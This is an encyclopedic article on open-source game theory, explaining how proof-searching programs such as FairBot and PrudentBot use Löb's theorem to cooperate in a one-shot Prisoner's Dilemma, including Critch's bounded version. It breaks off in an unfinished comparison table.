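# Open-source game theory and Löbian cooperation among AI agents, 2013–2019

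## Programs that read each other's source code before playing

Open-source game theory studies games between computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Its usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, designed programs that cooperate in a single round of this game. The designs use Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Two such programs can cooperate without having the same source code, and neither ever cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

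### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prison sentences and the name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without seeing the other's choice. The table gives Row's payoff first, then Column's, using the numbers from Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988).

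| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row therefore earns one more by defecting whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Playing a known, fixed number of rounds does not help, because the last round is a one-shot game in which both defect, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

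In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport nonetheless argued for C, reasoning that two perfectly rational players in identical positions must make the same choice. They then get either 2 each or 1 each, so Row should pick C. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality" and argued that players need only know that they think alike for the reasoning to hold. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues describe this view as controversial in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The obvious objection is that Row's choice does not cause Column's.

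Howard set that dispute aside and built a model in which programs replace people. The model lets each program read the other's source code instead of assuming that each player knows the other is rational. The idea came from Ken Binmore, who had suggested games between players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a complete program) written on their foreheads. Binmore still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

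### Submitting a program instead of a move

In the new game, each player submits a program. Program A receives program B's source code and returns a move, C or D, written A(B). Program B does the same with A's source code, and the players receive the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for A(B) and B(A). Since every program has to return a move, Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, either bars programs that might never stop or counts their move as D.

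In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs, each able to read the other's source code, such that neither player gains by submitting a different program. The argument for D compared Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed, so it does not carry over to the choice of a program, where changing Row's program can change what Column's program does. Two DefectBots, which return D whatever they read, still form a program equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against DefectBot. CooperateBot, which always returns C, does not secure cooperation, because the other player can submit DefectBot and get 3.

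A better candidate is a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, Howard in 1988 (having learned of McAfee's result just before going to press), Ariel Rubinstein in a 1998 book, and Tennenholtz in 2004. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation. CliqueBot is also unexploitable: it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

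Howard calculated the scores for a tournament of five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect, in which every program plays every other once. Each defector gets 9 points and each CliqueBot gets 13.

CliqueBot has to compare its opponent's source code with its own. It cannot simply store its full text, because that text would have to include the stored copy, which would have to include another copy, and so on. Programmers solve this with a quine, a program that can reproduce its own text because it holds its instructions once as instructions and once as data. Howard's version, in BASIC, has 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines again as DATA statements, and a final END. It first compares the stored lines with the first half of the opponent's program, then puts the word DATA in front of each line and compares them with the second half. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result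 about computation, guarantees that a similar construction exists for any program that needs to refer to itself.

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so trivial changes to its source code prevent cooperation. If someone adds a comment, or a few extra spaces in Howard's example, the new program will defect against the old one even though both follow the same strategy. Writing the program in another language has the same effect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote in BASIC while McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory, so the two original CliqueBots would have defected against each other.

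Howard suggested loosening the test by comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the programs could differ elsewhere. One could also give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents. But someone still has to foresee every acceptable piece of code, and Barasz and colleagues object that all the reasoning about whom to cooperate with then takes place outside the program. They wanted robust cooperation, which does not require the two programs to have the same source code.

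### Running the opponent

The obvious fix is to judge the opponent's code by what it does rather than how it looks. Program A runs its opponent with A's own source code as input, then returns the same move the opponent makes. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and comments or extra spaces in their code make no difference.

If program A chooses its move by running its opponent, it never reaches an answer when it plays a copy of itself. A runs the copy, which runs A, which runs the copy again, and so on without end. A commenter in *Reformalizing PD*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, remarked that this is not exactly the halting problem (the impossibility of deciding in general whether a program will stop), "but it rhymes".

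A limit on running time turns the endless loop into defection. Howard considered programs that simulate the opponent for N steps and play D if it has not finished by then. Let two copies with the same N meet. A run that contains a simulation of N steps is itself longer than N steps, so each copy cuts the other off and defects. A program with a much larger N can follow a program with a smaller one to the end, but it then watches that program give up and defect. (A later method gets mutual simulation to end in cooperation by adding a small element of chance.)

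Looking for outcomes consistent with both programs' rules does not always determine what they will play. If each program copies the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no outcome is consistent. Barasz and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier proposal by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, which looked for consistent outcomes and in many cases found several or none.

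### Proving what the opponent will do

One can often know what a program will return without running it. For example, a program might add up the first billion odd numbers and return C if the total is a perfect square. Running it takes a billion additions. But the first n odd numbers always add up to n², so a proof of a few lines shows that the program returns C.

A program that reasons like this needs a fixed definition of proof. The usual choice is proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. PA's statements are only about numbers, but source code is text, and one can encode any text as a number. The steps of a computation then become operations on numbers, and "A(B) = C" becomes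 a statement of arithmetic that PA may or may not prove.

A formal proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple procedure can always check it in finite time. A program can therefore search for a proof about its opponent by brute force, checking every possible text in order of length until one proves the desired statement. With a limit on length, the search always ends, whatever the opponent's code contains, because the program never runs that code. Without a limit, the search never ends if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by studying idealised agents that act on whether a proof exists at all. The statement to be proved can also refer to the searching program itself, by the same self-reference that CliqueBot uses.

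Logicians write □p for "there is a proof of p", which here means a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA). Because proofs can be encoded as numbers, □p is itself a statement of arithmetic, so PA can prove things about what PA proves. This matters when two programs both search for proofs, since each has to reason about what the other's search will find.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, says when PA can rely on its own proofs. It concerns statements of the form □p → p, "if p is provable, then p":

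If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □p → p ("if PA proves p, then p") only for statements p that it also proves. Let p be "17 is even". Anyone who trusts PA will accept that if PA proves 17 to be even, then 17 is even. But a PA proof of this conditional would give a PA proof that 17 is even, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove the conditional. PA does prove the conditional for "17 is odd", because it proves that 17 is odd. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency, is the case where p is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1.

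This apparent limitation is also useful to programmers, because they can write code that makes □p → p true for a p they choose.

### From a forum puzzle to a paper

Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, used the theorem in this way in a LessWrong post, *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). The post opens with a puzzle about a program that checks all proofs up to an enormous length. The program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. The puzzle is which number it returns, since either answer seems consistent. Let p be the statement "this program returns 1". The code guarantees that if there is a proof of p, then p holds, and this guarantee is provable in PA from the code. By Löb's theorem, p therefore has a proof, so the search finds it and the program returns 1.

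The post's harder puzzle has two programs, which may use different proof systems and length limits. Each returns 1, for cooperation, if it finds a proof that both return the same value. Slepnev was formalizing a strategy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had stated informally, which was to cooperate if and only if one expects the other to cooperate if and only if one does. Slepnev argued that the two programs cooperate with each other, and that such a program defects against one that always defects, since a sound proof system contains no proof that their moves are equal. The later FairBot is similar, but it looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates.

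The 2010 agents already limited proof length to 3^^^^3, a number far too large to write out in digits. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't account for proof length, so Slepnev had to rework Löb's proof, keeping track of the lengths. In the comments, Slepnev guessed that the necessary proof would run to about 10,000 symbols, so a brute-force search would involve about 2^10,000 candidates. Slepnev had studied the subject for only four days and warned in the post that the argument was probably wrong or incomplete, but readers checked it.

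Slepnev did not know of the academic work on CliqueBot at the time. Slepnev's *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* (2012) describes how the papers turned up by accident after the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire had searched the literature at Slepnev's request and missed them. As far as Slepnev could tell, nobody in academia had found Löbian cooperation, the mutual cooperation that follows from Löb's theorem. In May 2012, Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation version 2* presented parts of a draft paper. It described a set of different programs that cooperate with one another and stated a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, leaving the proof for later. The paper stayed unpublished.

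According to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), LaVictoire came to the subject by trying to formalise Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", an account of rational choice. This led to an agent called Masquerade. In August 2012 Slepnev pointed out that Löb's theorem gave Masquerade a fatal flaw. A month later LaVictoire fixed it by letting the agent move up through a series of formal systems, and started writing a paper.

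The work continued at a three-week MIRI workshop in April 2013. Twelve people took part, though only five stayed throughout, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Changes to Masquerade led the group to modal agents, whose moves depend only on what is provable about their opponents' moves. Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that works out how any two modal agents play against each other. Near the end of the workshop, Paul Christiano came up with PrudentBot, a refinement of FairBot.

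LaVictoire announced the results on LessWrong in June 2013. In December, Benja Fallenstein found and fixed a gap in the argument that two modal agents' moves depend only on their logical descriptions. The corrected paper by Barasz and colleagues appeared on arXiv in January 2014, and LaVictoire and colleagues presented a shorter version at an AAAI-14 workshop later that year. Both versions credit Slepnev's unpublished draft with the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

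## Cooperating on proof: FairBot, PrudentBot and modal agents

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. In symbols, FairBot(X) = C if and only if □[X(FairBot) = C]. This idealised version has no limit on proof length.

FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound, meaning that PA proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates with X, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so X does cooperate. FairBot defects against DefectBot because a sound system cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates.

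### Two FairBots

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates if the other provably cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Barasz and colleagues prove that they cooperate. The proof treats the players as separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, and does not assume that they make the same move. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

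1. PA proves □A → B, because FairBot₂'s code makes it cooperate if there is a proof of A. PA proves □B → A in the same way from FairBot₁'s code.
2. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Putting these together, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

A and B are therefore both provable. FairBot₂ cooperates because A is provable, and FairBot₁ cooperates because B is, so each player gets 2. If one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's FairBot defects too and the player who switched gets 1, so two FairBots are also a program equilibrium.

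The same argument does not work for mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. Even if PA proved that FairBot₁ defects, it would follow that FairBot₂ defects only if PA did not also prove that FairBot₁ cooperates. That requires PA to be consistent, which PA cannot prove.

The proof uses the source code only in step 1. Changing the comments, variable names or programming language makes no difference as long as PA can still prove □A → B and □B → A. LaVictoire and colleagues note that a FairBot written in BASIC will cooperate with one written in the language of recursion theory, unlike the two original CliqueBots.

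The FairBots can even use different proof systems. Suppose each searches for proofs in its own system, and both systems include everything that PA proves. A PA proof of A is then also a proof in FairBot₂'s system, so □A → B still holds, with □ still standing for proof in PA. The rest of the argument goes through unchanged. One FairBot could use PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other could use PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They would still cooperate, although their axioms contradict each other. (The second FairBot would no longer be unexploitable. It would cooperate with an agent that cooperates only if PA contains a contradiction, and that agent in fact defects.)

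### Defecting against CooperateBot

PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it and gets 2. It could have had 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues think that seeing this as decency towards a trusting opponent treats programs too much like people, and they give a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The cold virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put you in hospital, where there would be a small chance of a full outbreak, though it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but that doesn't seem a good reason to repay it by going out and infecting your friends.

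Hardly anyone would cooperate with the virus. It does not predict what you will do, so your choice has no effect on its mutations. Almost anything unaffected by your decisions could be described as a CooperateBot, and an agent that cooperated with all such things would keep making pointless sacrifices. The authors acknowledge that the case changes if the virus can predict its host's behaviour, since you might then negotiate with it. It also changes if you care about viruses as much as about friends, but then the payoffs are no longer those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

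PrudentBot avoids the problem with a second test. It cooperates with X if both of these hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot passes, and the two cooperate by the Löbian argument above. Two PrudentBots also cooperate.

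The second test uses PA+1 because PA is too weak to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects there only if PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA+1 has as an axiom. Oesterheld makes the general point that if PA were inconsistent, these agents would always cooperate, because they would find a proof of anything.

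### Working out the moves without searching for proofs

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about its opponent's moves against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. One can write its whole strategy as a short formula in which every mention of an opponent's move stands inside a □. PrudentBot's formula is

PrudentBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(PA is consistent → X(DefectBot) = D).

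The last part expresses provability in PA+1, since PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from PA's consistency. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a copy of itself with an added comment, whereas modal agents treat any two opponents alike if PA proves that they always behave the same.

These formulas belong to provability logic, a branch of logic that studies which general statements about □ are true. Provability logic gives a way to calculate the moves without searching for proofs. The method works out both players' moves at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting □p as true at a stage if p is true at every earlier stage. Each player's actual move is the one on which its sequence of moves settles.

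Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so □p holds there for every p, even 0 = 1, as if PA were inconsistent. "PA is consistent" holds from stage 1 onwards, "PA+1 is consistent" from stage 2 onwards, and so on. Since all these systems are in fact consistent, the early stages do not describe the real situation, and an agent's actual move is the one that persists through the later stages. At any stage, p counts as provable in PA+1 if it holds at every earlier stage except stage 0.

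The table gives the move of the program named first.

| Match | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
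| PrudentBot with PA in both tests, against itself | C | D | D | D | D |

When FairBot plays itself, it cooperates at stage 0 because there is no earlier stage at which its opponent could have defected. It then cooperates at every later stage because its opponent cooperated at all the earlier ones. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at stage 0 and defects from stage 1 onward, because DefectBot defected at stage 0.

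When PrudentBot plays FairBot, it also checks how FairBot plays against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at stage 0, which the PA+1 test excludes, so PrudentBot keeps cooperating with FairBot. PrudentBot also cooperates with CooperateBot at stages 0 and 1, because the test has no stages to examine yet. At stage 2 the test covers stage 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot from then on.

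The last row shows the result of replacing PA+1 with PA. PrudentBot, like FairBot, plays C against DefectBot at stage 0. The weaker test counts that stage, so at stage 1 each PrudentBot fails the other's test, and both defect from then on. This version also defects against FairBot.

The calculation always gives a single answer. Each move depends only on moves at earlier stages, so one can fill in the table from left to right. Logicians use a fixed-point theorem to prove that any set of such formulas has exactly one solution, which a program can compute.

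Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program does this calculation. According to *A primer on provability logic*, an online introduction to the methods behind the paper, questions in this logic can be very hard to compute in the worst case. But the program was fast enough to check all the paper's examples. This speed applies to agents given as formulas, not to a program that receives arbitrary source code and has to find an actual proof. Oesterheld noted in 2022 that a PrudentBot with limited proof length still raised open problems.

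### Why PrudentBot needs DefectBot

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot only if it consults some third party, such as by testing the opponent against DefectBot. A commenter on the forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* called the DefectBot test "a little hacked", arguing that what matters is whether the opponent would defect against you if you defected.

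Suppose a modal agent X chooses its move based only on what is provable about its opponent's move against X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can also prove that this proof exists, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. FairBot and CooperateBot are therefore identical under X's rule, so X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

Letting X reason about its own move as well would not help, because the paper shows that any such rule is equivalent to one without those statements. This limit affected the version of PrudentBot proposed in the forum post, which checks what the opponent would do given a proof that PrudentBot defects, with no third party involved. The post's author later could not prove that this version cooperates with FairBot, and thought the problem was probably fatal.

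### No modal agent is best against every opponent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but it misses some chances to cooperate. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The agent is unexploitable if PA is sound, and it cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot still defects against it, because PrudentBot's second test requires PA+1 to prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. That amounts to PA+1 proving its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

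PrudentBot would cooperate with this agent if it used PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, for its second test. Barasz and colleagues note that an even stronger system for that test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it any less safe. But they use a family of agents called WaitFairBot to show that no modal agent can respond well to every opponent. WaitFairBot with setting K defects at every stage up to K. After that, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every earlier stage from K on.

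Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot may cooperate with it at first, but by some stage n it has settled on D. If K is larger than n, WaitFairBot behaves just like DefectBot until after the agent has settled. The agent therefore plays D at stage K, and WaitFairBot never cooperates with it. A FairBot that looked for proofs in PA+(K+1) would ignore the stages up to K and get mutual cooperation, but for any such FairBot there is a WaitFairBot with a larger K.

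Other opponents reward bad play. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against PrudentBot and every other unexploitable agent. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent can score best against every opponent.

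An alternative goal is an agent that makes the right move in each match, regardless of how other agents punish it elsewhere. JustBot is an obstacle to this. It stores FairBot's source code and cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. JustBot behaves exactly as FairBot does, but it never checks how X treats JustBot. A program that compares source code could therefore cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, getting a payoff of 3 against JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents have to treat FairBot and JustBot alike.

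The paper describes TrollBot and JustBot as agents one would not expect to meet outside a thought experiment, and calls PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents one might plausibly encounter. It leaves open whether some weaker standard of optimality would work. A later commenter on *Modal combat*, Arbital's online explanation of the subject, thought the evidence pointed against there being a deeply useful standard of this kind.

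### Other games

PrudentBot's tests are built around mutual cooperation, an obvious target in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alex Mennen's *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017) extended modal agents to games with other moves and more players. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins otherwise. The ordinary game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Mennen proved that there is no Nash equilibrium if the players submit modal agents instead, even if each player picks an agent at random.

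The reason is that modal agents eventually settle on a move. Suppose player 2 knows that player 1 will submit one of a hundred modal agents. Player 2 can submit an agent that, at each stage, plays the move that beats its opponent's move at the previous stage. By some stage N all hundred opponents have settled, so player 2's agent can stop adjusting there and still beat all of them. If player 1 picks from infinitely many agents, some finite set still has nearly all the probability, and player 2 can beat every agent in that set. Player 1 can do the same to player 2. Each player can therefore bring their chance of winning as close to 1 as they like, but they cannot both win, so there is no equilibrium. Equilibria return if the agents themselves can choose their moves at random.

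Mennen also changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that a lone defector gets 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium, getting 2 each, but the players could average 5 each by randomizing which of them exploits the other. Mennen constructed an equilibrium that achieves this. It needs agents of unlimited complexity, because for any fixed limit, a player could submit an agent that defects when it detects that it is about to be exploited.

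Chance could also favour one player, giving them an average of 7 and the other 3, and both would still do better than with two PrudentBots. Löb's theorem does not settle which division they should choose. Two programs that each accept an equal split if they find a proof that the other accepts it will agree on an equal split, and two programs that do the same for a 7–3 split will agree on that. But if one program looks only for the equal split and the other only for the uneven one, they will not agree. Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems. The natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games turn those games into coordination or bargaining problems but do not solve them.

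With three players, an agreed split may not be stable. In one of Mennen's examples, three pirates divide ten gold coins, and any two who propose the same division can impose it. Whatever the three submit, some pair could do better by taking the third pirate's share. The same holds when they submit modal agents, with or without random moves.

### When the source code may be false

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." The setup is artificial, and they single out its perfectly reliable exchange of source code. FairBot's guarantee applies to the code it reads, so if a player shows it CooperateBot's code but runs DefectBot, FairBot finds a valid proof of cooperation, cooperates and gets 0.

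## Agents that can search only proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot have no limit on proof length, so a real program running their searches might never finish. MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016) reports that some readers objected to these infinite methods and worried that some results would not carry over to finite computations. It announced Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which he wrote at MIRI.

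Critch studied FairBot_k, which checks every text of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects:

FairBot_k(X) = C ↔ □_k[X(FairBot_k) = C]

FairBot_k always finishes, and it is unexploitable for every k for the same reason as FairBot. With k = 10 it defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof about CooperateBot fits into ten characters. When k is large enough, it finds the proof and cooperates. It is harder to determine what FairBot_k does against itself when k is very large.

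### Why most people expect defection

FairBot_k cooperates with its copy only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the copy cooperates. The copy cooperates only if it finds such a proof about the first program, and so on. A proof that spelled out this whole chain would never end, so both searches would fail and both programs would defect. The same answer seems to follow from the fact that cooperation and defection both look consistent. If nothing favours either, there should be no short proof of cooperation, and a program that finds no proof defects.

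By 2016 Critch had put the question informally to dozens of experts, and most expected defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports similar results from several talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in total. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof. This evidence is anecdotal, and the answers at the talks were not independent because people had discussed the puzzle together first.

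Critch also had doubts about whether Löbian cooperation would survive a limit on proof length. In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people expected it to, but none had a satisfactory proof. Critch wondered whether the proof was hard to write up because the claim was false. The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied proofs of limited length, and some LessWrong posts had discussed similar questions, but their results did not quite apply. The difficulty was that the agents' code contains the length limit k, so raising k to allow a longer proof also changes the program that the proof is about.

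### One proof for every k

Critch's solution was to prove a statement about all large k at once. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than any multiple of log k. The parametric bounded Löb theorem is then:

If PA proves "for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", there is a number k₂ such that PA proves "for all k > k₂, p(k)".

Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with itself" and let f(k) = k. FairBot_k's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true, and PA can prove this for all k. The theorem then implies that FairBot_k cooperates with itself once k is large enough.

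The proof assumes that the formal system has a notation in which a number k can be written in about log k characters. The most basic notation for arithmetic, which writes 3 as "the successor of the successor of the successor of 0", would need more than k. The system must also allow abbreviations. Finally, for any proof of n characters, there must be a second proof, of at most e·n characters, that the first is valid, where e is a constant that depends on the system.

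The argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof lengths. It uses a second limit, g(k), which grows faster than log k but stays well below f(k). If f(k) = k, then g(k) can be the square root of k.

1. By the same kind of self-reference that CliqueBot uses, there is a formula ψ(k) for which PA proves, for all k, ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)). In words, ψ(k) means "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
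2. Suppose ψ(k) does have a proof that short. Joining it to the equivalence in step 1 gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k). This costs g(k) characters plus some multiple of log k, since PA has already proved the equivalence for all k and one only has to fill in the number.
3. On the same supposition, one can write out a check of the proof of ψ(k). The result is a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k), and it costs about e·g(k) characters.
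4. Joining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about (1 + e)·g(k) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k) when k is large. PA therefore proves, for all large k, that □_g(k) ψ(k) → □_f(k) p(k).
5. The theorem's assumption is that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). Combined with step 4, this gives □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), which by step 1 is equivalent to ψ(k). PA has now proved ψ(k) for all large k.
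6. That proof is a single text of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters, so for large k the result fits within g(k). PA can verify this too, so it proves □_g(k) ψ(k). By step 5 it then proves p(k).

One proof covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds length that grows only with the number of digits in k. If every k needed a separate proof, the proofs might grow as fast as the limit and never fit. For k = 10^12, the limit is a trillion characters, while k itself has 40 binary digits. Suppose, for illustration, that the general proof took a billion characters and k had to be inserted in a million places. The insertions would add 40 million characters, and the total would still be about a thousandth of the limit.

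The argument also avoids the endless chain that people expect. It never describes the opponent's search step by step. It relies only on the fact that the search will find a proof if a short enough one exists. (Finding it by checking every text in order would take time exponential in its length.)

Critch's 2016 paper gives no value for the threshold k₂. Critch and colleagues use k = 10^12 when they pose a puzzle of this kind, but they prove the answer only "for k large" and do not calculate whether 10^12 is large enough. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), also covers systems in which the length of a proof that another proof is valid can be any increasing computable function of the original proof's length, rather than a constant multiple of it. The limit f(k) then has to grow fast enough to allow for these longer proofs. Critch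 and colleagues think the constant multiple is realistic for actual proof systems.

### Fair agents with different limits

Two programmers may choose different values of k. If one submits FairBot_m and the other submits FairBot_n with a vastly larger n, the number n alone may take more than m characters to write. FairBot_m could then never find a proof about its opponent. Critch dealt with this by letting the search include longer proofs when the opponent's source code is long.

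Let G be an increasing function. An agent with limit k is G-fair if it cooperates whenever a proof of at most k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters shows that the opponent cooperates with it. Critch proved that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate with each other once both limits are above some threshold. The agents can have different limits and otherwise different code, as long as the proof system can verify that both are G-fair.

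G-fairness requires an agent to cooperate when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, but does not require it to defect when there is none, so CooperateBot is G-fair although anyone can exploit it. FairBot_k with the longer search is both G-fair and unexploitable. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove. Critch's theorem therefore does not cover PrudentBot.

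Because of the length limit, an opponent must also cooperate in a way that FairBot_k can verify. If the opponent's code is too complicated to allow a short proof of cooperation, FairBot_k defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see this as a useful incentive for programmers to write code that others can understand. They leave open when a population containing such agents would evolve towards G-fairness.

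Critch also argued that FairBot_k's choice is a problem for causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. FairBot_k cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Its own move cannot change the opponent's, so the theory recommends defecting and getting 3 instead of 2. But if a program written to follow that advice played against FairBot_k, FairBot_k would find no proof that the program cooperates and would defect, so both would get 1.

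A causal decision theorist could reply that the real decision is which program to submit, and that causal decision theory can recommend submitting FairBot_k. This reply works for a programmer who chooses in advance, but it is less helpful to an agent that makes its own decision after reading the other agent's code, while the other agent reads its decision procedure.

### Is the threshold an ordinary number?

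Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that Critch's theorem might be true but doubted that it applied to real programs. Non-standard models satisfy PA's axioms but contain elements larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a model, an object can count as a proof even though it is infinitely long when viewed from outside the model. Stevens argued that an agent reasoning in PA cannot tell which model it is in, so the threshold k₂ might be non-standard, in which case FairBot_k would never reach its proof in a finite number of steps.

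The theorem is a statement about PA, and its threshold k₂ is fixed outside the system. Stevens mistakenly treats the whole theorem, including "there is a number k₂", as a statement inside a model of PA. PA's proof of "for all k > k₂, p(k)" is a finite text with k₂ written out in it, so k₂ must be an ordinary number. Whatever PA proves holds in all its models, including the ordinary whole numbers, so FairBot_k cooperates with itself for every ordinary k above k₂. The program only checks finite texts, so it does not need to identify which model it is in.

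If PA is sound and proves that some threshold exists, then some ordinary number is a threshold, even if PA doesn't name one. An unsound system could prove that a threshold exists when no ordinary number is one. For example, PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, although no ordinary number does. A practical version of the objection remains, because an ordinary number can be too large for any computer to use.

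### The same theorem can produce defection

Critch and colleagues call FairBot_k "DUPOC", for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". They compare it with three other agents that search for proofs of up to k characters.

| Agent | Looks for a proof that | If it finds one | If not | Against a copy, for large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
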